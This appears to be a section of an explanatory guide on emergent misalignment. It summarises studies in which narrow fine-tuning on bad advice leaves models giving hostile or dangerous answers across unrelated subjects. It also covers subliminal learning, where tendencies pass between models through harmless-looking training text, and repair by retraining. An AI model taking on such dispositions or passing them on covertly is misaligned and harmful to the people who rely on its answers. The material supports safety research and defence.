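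### When a narrow fault spreads

Fine-tuning a model on bad answers in one area can make it behave badly in many others, an effect researchers call emergent misalignment. For instance, a model trained on poor financial advice may give hostile or dangerous answers to questions about relationships or politics. People trying to correct a model could accidentally cause this if their training examples contain enough bad advice.

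Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, studied how bad behaviour learned in fine-tuning spreads in Llama, Qwen and Olmo assistants with 7 to 14 billion parameters. They wrote good and bad answers for three subjects (medicine, finance and sport) and four tasks (advice, tutoring, critique and summarising), then fine-tuned a model on the bad answers for one combination of subject and task at a time. The bad behaviour spread more readily to other subjects than to other tasks. Someone who has trained a model to give medical advice should therefore test its advice on money and sport, since a check of its medical summaries could miss the problem.

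The quality of the training examples affects how much broad misalignment they cause, but even well-intended examples may cause some. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, fine-tuned models on answers to chemistry questions from a public forum. The answers with the most negative votes caused the most broad misalignment, but even the highest-rated ones caused some. Zhang and colleagues also tried varying the learning rate over the course of training, but found no schedule that taught the narrow data equally well without the broader misalignment.

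Narrow training may cause misalignment partly by stripping away the safety training and exposing the pretrained model underneath, as elasticity would suggest, but that isn't the whole explanation. Zhang and colleagues compared the harmlessness scores of the pretrained and misaligned models question by question. On their larger sets of questions, the correlation averaged about 0.3, so the pretrained model's scores account for roughly 9% of the variation in the misaligned model's scores (0.3² = 0.09).

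Training a model on documents about well-behaved AI doesn't seem to protect it from harmful fine-tuning either. Tice and colleagues fine-tuned their assistants on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or reckless advice about sport. All of them became broadly misaligned, including the one that had trained on such documents throughout.

Misalignment can pass between models even through text that looks harmless. In subliminal learning, a model trained on another model's outputs picks up that model's tendencies, even though the outputs are unrelated to them. Askin and colleagues found this when both models started from the same assistant. Many methods for adding facts use a language model to write the training documents, sometimes the same model that will train on them. A holder should use an unmodified copy of the model to write the documents, because reading them for bad content might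 not reveal a problem.

Misalignment caused by bad training is often easy to repair. Askin and colleagues fine-tuned their misaligned models on good answers, again for one subject and task at a time. Most combinations brought the rate of misaligned answers close to zero across a broad set of questions, whichever task had caused the misalignment. These models had been well-behaved assistants before the bad training, so the good answers may have mostly restored an old disposition rather than created a new one.
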